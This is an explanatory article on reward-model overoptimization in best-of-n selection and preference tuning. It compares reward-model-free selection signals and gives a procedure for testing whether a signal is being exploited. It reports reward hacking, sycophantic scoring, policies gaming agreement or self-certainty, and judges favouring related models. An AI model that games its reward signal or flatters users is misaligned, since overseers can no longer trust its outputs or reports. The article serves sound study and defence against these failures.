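# Does Selecting Responses Without a Reward Model Avoid Reward Exploitation?

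## What reward-model exploitation is, and the signals proposed instead

Reward-model exploitation occurs when developers optimize one model's text for a score given by another model, and past some point the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking and treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

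### Policies, reward models and best-of-n selection

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program generates a response by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so two runs on the same prompt usually produce different responses. A model used this way is called a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns to each situation a probability distribution over actions. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

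After pretraining a policy on raw text, developers usually tune it on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. The difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a person will pick. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0 means even odds and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring response. Developers then adjust the policy's weights to raise the average score of its responses, commonly with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. Both methods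 are forms of preference tuning.

Best-of-n selection can use the same reward model without changing the language model's weights. The program draws n responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The selection signal is the number or vote that decides which response to keep. In this case, it is the reward model's score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item. Similarly, the highest-scoring response tends to be one that the reward model overrated. Each extra draw adds another chance for an overrated response to score highest.

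### Measuring the rise and fall

People had noticed this effect for years before anyone measured it carefully, because careful measurement needs a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a frozen "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. Because the gold score required no human judgments, they could compute it at every level of optimization. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

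One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also rated the pothole answer above the sponge, which shows that it is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. The researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people want.

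To place different runs on one axis they needed a measure of how hard they had pushed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀: the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts its weight on responses that π₀ would seldom produce. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n selection follows

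R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R counts the gain over the initial policy, α is the slope at the start and β governs how fast the returns decay. A little calculus puts the peak at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. At d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak, the whole gain is gone, and beyond that a single unselected sample does better. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran n up to 60,000, where the curve still held. That advance test is the best reason to take it seriously. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models held out longer, and a policy five times larger peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

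The KL divergence of best-of-n selection can be calculated directly. If all the responses the policy could give are ordered from lowest score to highest, each has a position u on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Because log u averages −1/n there, the result is log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms.

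| n | KL = log n − (n−1)/n | d | Exact KL with two equally likely outcomes | Highest possible win rate by the signal's own ranking, n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.69 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 98% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the source for the fourth and fifth columns, shows that the KL divergence formula earlier papers had treated as exact is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the policy has so many possible responses that the n draws rarely repeat, but it can be far above it when there are few. For a policy that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. This gap matters for multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers. The win rate in the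 last column is the share of cases in which the signal ranks the selected response above a fresh single draw. It approaches 100% as n grows, even if the responses get no better.

The derivation does not use the reward model. Any signal that gives each response a fixed score without ties moves the policy by the same amount at the same n, so token probabilities and reward models can be plotted on the same axis. Agreement among samples does not meet this condition, because a response's score then depends on the other samples drawn.

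The formula also shows how slowly d grows with n. If the gold score peaks at n = 16, it falls back to its single-sample level at twice the peak's d, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.3, or n of roughly 4,200. If the peak is at n = 64, the score returns to that level near n = 890,000. On this curve, someone drawing a few dozen samples is unlikely to do worse than with one sample, though they may well have passed the best n.

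### Why the curve bends

Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the true score plus independent noise, where the true score and the noise are both normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected true gain is the proxy gain times Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, the expected true gain is half the proxy gain. The gap between the two gains widens as the proxy score rises, but the expected true score still rises.

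They attribute the downturn to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a reward model can learn to reward length and keep doing so for answers longer than any it was trained on. Heavy selection finds those answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions on how selection shifts the distribution of scores, expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets heavier. It can therefore rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. Which of these happens depends on the true reward, so someone has to measure it.

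Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found this pattern without a gold model, by checking answers against known solutions. They sampled responses from a policy with 3 billion parameters and selected among them with an open-source reward model. On GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The pattern is therefore not an artefact of using one reward model to grade another, at least for a small policy and a modest reward model.

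### What the 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and reported that its effect on α and β was less tidy than that of model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a law for it. Their theory is stylized. The true rewards of all possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant, M comparisons are available, and the optimized policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from the initial one. They prove that no method can then gain more than

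σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

and they construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this ceiling. While K is the smaller term, the gain grows as √K, that is, in proportion to d, which matches the early part of the 2022 curve. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons have no more information to give and further optimization buys nothing. The advice is to let the KL budget grow with log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n selection grows like log n, this amounts to letting n grow as some power of M. The theorem yields a plateau and no decline, because the construction uses an ideal proxy, the best estimate anyone could form from the comparisons. The decline comes from real proxies falling short of that.

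The authors used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Returns to more preference data therefore diminish steeply: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The abstract's "97% to 99%" covers only the runs with noiseless labels, so the exact shape is less certain than that range suggests. With realistic noise, which flipped a third of the labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and for the smallest proxy log M fitted slightly better than its square root. The authors leave human labels and actual policy training to future work.

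Without a reward model, M is zero, and their bound then puts the ceiling at zero. This is because Aouad and colleagues assume that how likely the initial policy is to give a response is unrelated to how good the response is. Selecting by the policy's own probabilities, or by agreement among its samples, relies on this assumption being false. For many factual and mathematical questions it plainly is false to some degree, since trained models answer correctly more often than chance. How much these selection methods gain from this has to be measured.

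### Four faults blamed on reward models

Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of their quality, as defined in *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting such biases. For example, a reward model biased toward length would score a padded paragraph naming three benefits of exercise above one plain sentence naming the same three. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to exaggerate one trait of a response at a time, and found that reward models preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that an older one rewarded verbosity while several newer ones penalized it, even scoring short wrong answers above long correct ones.

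A reward model is sycophantic when it gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user or praise them, such as a reply that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right and added a wrong answer as the user's own suggestion. The reward models then scored that wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Human preferences may be part of the cause, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored sycophantic responses about as often as their human judges did. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for humans, which is directly relevant to proposals to let a model grade itself.

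Stylistic flattery occurs when a reward model scores a response higher for features that make it look good, such as list formatting, technical vocabulary or a confident tone. For example, a response describing three benefits of exercise scores higher when the policy numbers them. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. People like lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those cases. They disagreed more than 50% of the time for jargon and for vague claims. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average.

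Overoptimization is the stage at which more selection or training on a signal lowers an independent measure of quality, one that neither the policy nor the signal influences. The riddle above is a small example, with "A sponge" selected at n = 10 and a tornado at n = 100. Exploitation begins earlier, as soon as the signal's score rises without a matching rise in the independent measure. Common countermeasures are ensembles of reward models and limits on n.

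Correcting one fault can worsen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a strong reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Average responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

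### Signals that need no reward model

One way to address results like these is to drop the separate scorer and use information the policy already supplies. Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic problem eight times, and five responses end in 18 and three in 24. Selection by token probabilities keeps the response that the policy rated most likely. A variant called self-certainty keeps the response whose next-token distributions were, on average, farthest from uniform. Selection by agreement keeps 18, the most frequent answer (self-consistency), or, for open-ended text, the response most similar on average to the others (minimum Bayes risk selection). With self-judging, the policy grades its own responses, for instance through P(True), the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Selection by stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, keeps the response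 for which the policy states the highest confidence in words or numbers.

None of the four signals rewards length or praise by design, but each can fail in an obvious way. If the correct answer is 24, agreement selects the wrong one, and drawing more samples only makes that choice more likely. Removing the reward model at selection time also doesn't undo its earlier influence, since most policies in use have already gone through preference tuning. In the length-penalty runs of Lamparth and colleagues, confidence rose as accuracy fell, so selecting by the policy's stated confidence would have been affected by the same damage.

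### Selecting with a signal and training on it

Using a signal to pick among samples from a fixed policy is different from training the policy on that signal. Best-of-n selection can only choose from the n responses drawn, so it cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the policy. It also leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer who dislikes the results can stop using it.

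Training has neither safeguard. Each update changes the policy that produces the next batch of responses, so optimization pressure accumulates. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with its own α and β. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same proxy gain, and it reached a higher gold score before that score began to fall. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

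The proxy in those experiments stayed fixed while the policy changed, but a signal computed from the policy's own outputs changes with the policy. Label-free reinforcement learning uses such signals as rewards, without correct answers or human labels. A policy can reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer every time, and it can raise its self-certainty by sharpening its token distributions, whether or not the answers are right.

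Good performance on stored responses does not show that a signal will resist exploitation when it is used for selection or training. In a result about corrections to reward models, Lamparth and colleagues prove that four starting policies can have identical scores on a fixed test set but four different outcomes after optimization, ranging from real improvement to a fall in true reward. A test for exploitation therefore has to examine the responses that selection or training produces.

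## How to test whether a selection signal is being exploited

This test takes little compute for best-of-n selection because the policy does not change. A tester can store one set of responses and rerun the selection on it at many values of n and with several signals. The procedure below works for any selection signal, including a reward model.

### The procedure

The tester first draws a fixed pool of responses to each prompt, using the deployed system's sampling settings. The pool should be several times as large as the largest n. In *WebGPT*, a paper on a question-answering model with a web browser, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) showed how to get the result for every n from one such pool. They averaged over all its subsets of size n instead of drawing n new responses each time.

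This requires sorting the responses only once. Suppose the pool has N responses, ranked by the signal from lowest to highest. The response at rank j is selected from a subset of n only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(j − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of 256, the top response is selected in a quarter of the subsets of 64. A pool of 64 has only one such subset, so the result for n = 64 would rest on a single response per prompt. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used 256 responses to each of 500 maths problems.

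The shortcut fails when the signal is agreement among samples, because a response's score then depends on the other responses in the subset. For that signal, the tester draws random subsets of size n and takes a separate vote in each.

Next the tester chooses an independent measure. Answer keys and unit tests for code are the best options, followed by human raters who see neither the signal nor n. If the measure is noisy, the tester must not grade the winner with the same scores used to pick it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that with a noisy judge, the highest observed score can rise with n even when all the candidates are equally good. Its method uses three scores per response, picking the winner on two of them and grading it on the third, then rotating the roles and averaging the results.

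The tester then selects the response with the highest signal from n samples, for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. For each n, the plot shows the average signal, the independent measure and the unwanted features of the selected responses. Length is a token count. For agreement with the user, the tester includes prompts in which the user states a view, and records how often the selected response endorses it. For style, counts of list items, headings and bold phrases are enough. The average signal rises with n because selection keeps the highest value, so its rise is not evidence of anything. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) plots a reward model's score that kept rising at large n while accuracy fell, on two sets of maths problems and one of general-knowledge questions.

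The last step is to compare the signal with a random pick and with a reward model, using the same pool of responses for all three so that none benefits from luckier draws. A random pick's expected score is the pool average, which is also the n = 1 point. This baseline matters because some signals do worse than no selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on stored answers to Python programming problems. With three of them, correctness fell as soon as n exceeded 1 and was 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points lower by n = 32.

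Shah and Li warn against counting responses to the same prompt as independent evidence. The tester should compute one difference per prompt, such as accuracy at n = 64 minus accuracy at n = 1, and take the standard error over prompts. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, 500 prompts give a 95% interval of about ±3.5 percentage points, so the test can miss smaller declines. The best n on the plot may also look best partly by chance, so the tester should choose n on half of the prompts and check it on the other half.

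### A worked example

Suppose that the signal, quality and length are jointly normal across the responses to a prompt, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal correlates 0.5 with quality and 0.4 with length. For jointly normal variables, it follows that

quality = 0.5 × signal + e,

where e is independent of the signal and averages zero. Selection uses only the signal, so e still averages zero among the winners. The expected quality of the selected response is therefore 0.5 × m(n), where m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. By the same argument its expected length is 0.4 × m(n).

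| n | Signal, m(n) | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.94 |

At n = 16, selection raises quality by 0.88 standard deviations and length by 0.71. Selecting directly on quality would have raised it by 1.77, so this signal captures about half of that gain. Going from 1 sample to 4 adds 0.51 to quality, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.29.

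Quality never starts to fall in this model, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation with normal noise. An extra draw cannot lower the highest value, so m(n) keeps rising, and so does half of m(n). The rise is slow. Yu and colleagues use the classical result that m(n) never exceeds √(2 log n) and approaches it for large n.

Meanwhile, the responses get longer. If the standard deviation of length is 80 tokens, the response selected at n = 64 is on average 75 tokens longer than a random one. Some of this may be legitimate, because good answers are sometimes long. If the signal were related to length only through quality, its correlation with length would be its correlation with quality, 0.5, times the correlation between quality and length. Quality and length would then have to correlate at 0.8 to produce the signal's 0.4 correlation with length. If the tester measures only 0.2 in the pool, the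 gain in quality accounts for 0.18 of the 0.71 standard deviation rise in length at n = 16, and the other 0.53 comes from selecting for length itself.

### What makes quality level off or fall

Quality keeps rising in the example because it rises linearly with the signal. For the general case, Gui and colleagues use the curve of average quality against rank within the pool. The expected quality of the selected response is the average of this curve, weighted by the density n·u^(n−1) from the KL calculation. They prove that expected quality can fall as n grows only if the curve slopes down somewhere. A tester can plot this curve from the same pool and check whether it falls at the top end.

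A signal's highest scores matter more as n grows. At n = 4, about 4% of selected responses come from the top 1% of the ranking. At n = 16 it is 15%, and at n = 64 it is 47%. A signal that is wrong only in its top 1% will therefore look fine at n = 4. Khalaf and colleagues built such a case with a proxy that equals the true reward except among its highest scores, where they reversed the relation. When they reversed the top 5%, a softer selection rule, which sometimes keeps a lower-scoring response, beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50.

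Errors with heavier tails than quality can produce the same bend. If the signal is again quality plus an independent error, but the error need not be normally distributed, a very high signal means high quality, a large error or both. Which is more likely depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

With standard normal errors, an error of 5 is only about 1/90 as likely as an error of 4, and an error of 10 is less than 1/13,000 as likely as an error of 9. Error alone becomes a less plausible explanation as the signal grows, so an extreme signal remains good evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, each additional unit of error is 0.37 times as likely as the last, whatever the error's size. The evidence for quality then stops growing, and the curve levels off. With a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 101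 is 96% as likely as an error of 100, so an extreme signal is almost no evidence of quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of extreme selection can depend on the tail of the signal's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the error is independent of quality, is slightly more than heavy-tailed in this sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. Then, as the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it returns to the overall average, so in the limit selection does no better than picking at random. If the error is independent of quality but its tail shrinks faster than every exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without limit.

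In simulations, Gui and colleagues found that quality returns to the average sooner as n grows when the errors have heavier tails. With t-distributed errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), quality began to fall before n = 512 at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although by their theory it must eventually return to the average. They conclude that testing on a pool can't validate values of n larger than the pool.

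Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. The larger one's scores on 16,000 ordinary responses looked close to normal, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. They also say that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. This weakens their reassuring result for light-tailed errors, which assumes independence.

A limited range does not protect signals such as P(True) and vote shares from exploitation in best-of-n selection. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the worst outcome when a policy trains on it. But best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of responses, so squeezing their scores into the interval from 0 to 1 without changing their order leaves every choice the same.

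*Catastrophic Goodhart* is mainly about training under a KL penalty, and part of it does not apply to selection. With heavy-tailed scores, a trained policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely moving from the initial policy, by giving slightly more probability to a few responses with enormous scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of tails, the average score under best-of-n selection can grow only like a power of log n. This limits how much the signal can rise, but it does not ensure that quality improves too.

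Normal errors can also do damage if they are larger on bad responses than on good ones. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, selection ended below a random pick, and one failing signal still had a rank accuracy (the share of pairs in the right order) of 83%. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for questions with right and wrong answers. If the signal is normal in both groups, with a higher mean μ_c for correct answers and a larger standard deviation σ_w for wrong ones, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one near

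n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are one unit apart and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 260 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3 and about 23 when it is 1.4. The formula only approximates the peak. Yano and colleagues also estimate n* without an answer key, by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and assuming the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. That assumption fails if the signal gives wrong answers higher scores on average, so the method cannot replace an independent measure.

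### Why a flat curve does not clear a signal

Selection can only choose among responses the policy produces. In the normal model, selection raises a feature's average by the product of m(n), the feature's correlation with the signal, and its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. If all the responses have the same amount of the feature, that standard deviation is zero and the feature does not rise with n.

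Suppose that preference tuning has left a policy agreeing with a user's mistaken claim in 19 of every 20 samples. The share of responses that agree is 95% before selection, so selection can raise it by at most 5 points, however strongly the signal favors agreement. A plot of that share will look almost flat even though nearly every mistaken user is still told they are right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a constant error in the score, which is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, and so the choice. But when nearly all the responses contain the same error, it usually reaches the user whichever response is selected.

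So the test also needs a reference from outside the policy. For accuracy, this is the answer key, and the tester should look at the level of accuracy as well as how it changes with n. For length and style, the reference can be answers that people write to a sample of the prompts. For agreement, the tester can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer. If accuracy before selection is 80% on the neutral version and 55% on the other, the policy already has a 25-point gap, and the plot shows whether selection narrows or widens it.

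A line can also be flat because the signal is unrelated to quality, in which case its results match those of random selection at every n. The line can also flatten when a question has few distinct answers. With only two options, for example, increasing n soon stops changing which answer is selected. Finally, there may be a trend that is too small to detect with the number of prompts used.

### Unfit judges

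Open-ended prompts have no answer key, and human ratings are slow, so testers often use a language model as the judge. The policy itself is unsuitable as the judge because it may accept a false claim for the same reason it made the claim, and because models tend to favor familiar text.

Models closely related to the policy are also unfit to judge it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each of 39 models by how much their answers, including their mistakes, overlapped beyond the chance level expected from their accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects real ability, but the correlation was still between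 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) documents that judges also favor models trained on text from a related generator, meaning the same model as the judge, a descendant of it, or a member of the same family. The bias grows as the relation gets closer and as generated text makes up more of the training data. A tester therefore has to know where the policy's training data came from as well as which company built the policy.

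Any model tuned on the same preferences as the policy is also unfit to judge its answers, even if its architecture is different. If the annotators liked long answers, the policy will have learned to write them and the judge to reward them, so the two will agree for a reason unrelated to quality. Nakano and colleagues evaluated their selected answers with a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data. This guards against quirks the first reward model learned from its own split, but not against a bias present throughout the dataset.

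An unrelated judge from another developer is better, though not fully independent, because Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The tester can check a judge on prompts with answer keys by comparing its error rates on responses selected at n = 1 and at n = 64. If the judge makes more mistakes in the policy's favor at n = 64, the signal is selecting responses that also fool the judge, and the judge's verdict on open-ended prompts will be too generous.

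## Selecting by token probabilities: likelihood and self-certainty

Token probabilities take the least extra computation to test of any signal, because the policy already computes them while generating a response. A selector still has to reduce them to one score per response, and the formula it uses determines what kind of text it favors.

### From token probabilities to one score

Suppose a response has m tokens, y₁ to yₘ. Write pᵢ(j) for the probability that the policy gives to token j at position i, and V for the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

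total log-probability = log p₁(y₁) + log p₂(y₂) + … + log pₘ(yₘ).

No term can be above zero, so an extra token never raises the total and almost always lowers it. Dividing the total by m gives the average log-probability, which removes this penalty on length. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability).

The response with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest average log-probability. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/2.

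The table compares three responses to "What is 17 × 24?", using invented probabilities. The responses are the bare answer, a worked solution, and the same solution with its last sentence repeated over and over.

| Response | Tokens | Probability of each token | Total log-probability | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 3 | 0.4 | −2.75 | −0.92 | 2.50 |
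| Worked solution | 60 | 0.9 | −6.32 | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| Worked solution with repeats | 200 | 0.9, then 0.99 for the repeats | −7.73 | −0.04 | 1.04 |

Total log-probability selects the bare answer, which is 36 times as probable as the worked solution even though the policy assigned much lower probabilities to its tokens. Average log-probability selects the response with the repeats. A token raises the average whenever its probability is above the geometric mean of the earlier tokens' probabilities, and the policy assigns high probabilities to the tokens of a sentence it has already written several times.

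Both scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy drew. Entropy and self-certainty use the whole distribution at each position:

entropy at position i = −Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j),

self-certainty at position i = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V·pᵢ(j)).

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. Self-certainty is KL(U ∥ p), where U is the uniform distribution over tokens and p is the policy's distribution, and it is 0 when all tokens are equally likely. The selector averages either measure over all positions, then keeps the response with the lowest entropy or the highest self-certainty.

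Entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on tokens that the policy would almost never write. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy is 0.17 and self-certainty is 2.08. If the probabilities are instead 0.97, 0.0299, 0.00005 and 0.00005, entropy is 0.14 and self-certainty is 4.45. The policy writes the first token 97% of the time in both cases, yet self-certainty more than doubles.

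The reason is clear when the formula is written in terms of logits, the raw scores z that the model converts into probabilities. Self-certainty equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), minus the mean logit, minus log V. When one token dominates, this is roughly the gap between the highest logit and the mean logit, minus log V. That gap has no upper limit, whereas average log-probability can't rise above 0 and entropy can't fall below 0. A policy could widen the gap by lowering the logits of tokens it never uses, without changing its output.

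### The most probable text is often bad text

The bias toward short outputs caused problems in machine translation long before anyone applied these scores to chat models. Translation systems were designed to output the single most probable translation, called the mode. To find it, they used beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial translations one token at a time. It drops the other candidates early, so it often misses the mode.

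Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that finds the mode exactly. Extra tokens can only lower the total, so the program abandons any partial translation whose total has fallen below that of the best complete one. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences from an English–German test set, including almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The exact program scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Beam search scored 30.3, even though it missed the mode on 57.7% of sentences.

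An empty translation needs only one token, the marker that ends the text. If the policy gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation is more likely than a 20-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.7, since 0.7²⁰ is about 0.0008. Dividing by length corrected the lengths, but quality was still slightly lower than with plain beam search. On the 48.3% of sentences used for that comparison, exact search with length division scored 36.4, against 37.0 for beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that dividing by length doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model.

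Best-of-n selection is less exposed to this fault, because it can only choose a response that the policy has sampled. An empty response with probability 0.001 appears at least once in 64 draws about 6% of the time, and in 1,000 draws about 63% of the time. When one appears, selection by total log-probability will probably choose it, so the fault becomes more likely as n grows.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the fault lies in choosing the mode rather than in the model. They drew 1,000 translations of each held-out sentence, translating in both directions between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. The distinct translations together covered, on average, 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. They say probability is spread so thinly that the most likely translation is close to arbitrary. Ordinary samples matched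 human translations reasonably well in length and word choice, while beam search outputs differed more and were usually shorter. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that the mode is a poor guide but examines what causes bad modes. One cause, which Eikema and Aziz recount from earlier work, is that some "translations" in the training data are copies of the source sentence, so models give copies too much probability.

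They also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) on open-ended text. Human ratings improved as likelihood rose, up to a point, and then got worse. Length was held fixed, so it can't have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern with reward models, but the likelihood score here was not trained on preferences. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a learned reward model.

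Repetition is a likely contributor. *DharmaOCR* (2026) summarizes a finding by Holtzman and colleagues that a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a text that starts to loop becomes steadily more probable. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that language models tend to repeat even in single predictions. The token a model predicted next had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token in human text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces part of this tendency to the training data, finding across five datasets that models repeated themselves more when their training text was more repetitive.

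### What each measure selects in a modern chat model

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty as a selection signal in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* and compared it with perplexity, entropy and two related measures. They drew 64 responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters.

On the fourth of five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, Kang and colleagues sorted responses into correct, incorrect and no answer. Perplexity gave a disproportionate share of its best scores to responses with no answer, many of which had looped, stopped early or rambled on without following the instructions. Self-certainty scored those responses low, and it scored correct answers higher on average than incorrect ones. Before comparing how accurately each measure selects responses, they removed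 every response without an extractable answer. Their comparison therefore leaves out perplexity's worst failure, and their accuracy figures apply only when the same filter is used.

They then plotted each measure against response length on LiveBench-Math, a newer set of maths questions. Longer responses got more favorable scores on every measure except self-certainty, which stayed roughly level. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) supports this finding for perplexity and entropy, which both fell as outputs from a Llama 3.1 model of the same size got longer in translation, summarization and school maths. In translation, the quality scores hardly depended on length, so quality did not justify the preference for longer outputs. Total log-probability has the opposite bias, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) notes that it marks longer responses as more uncertain.

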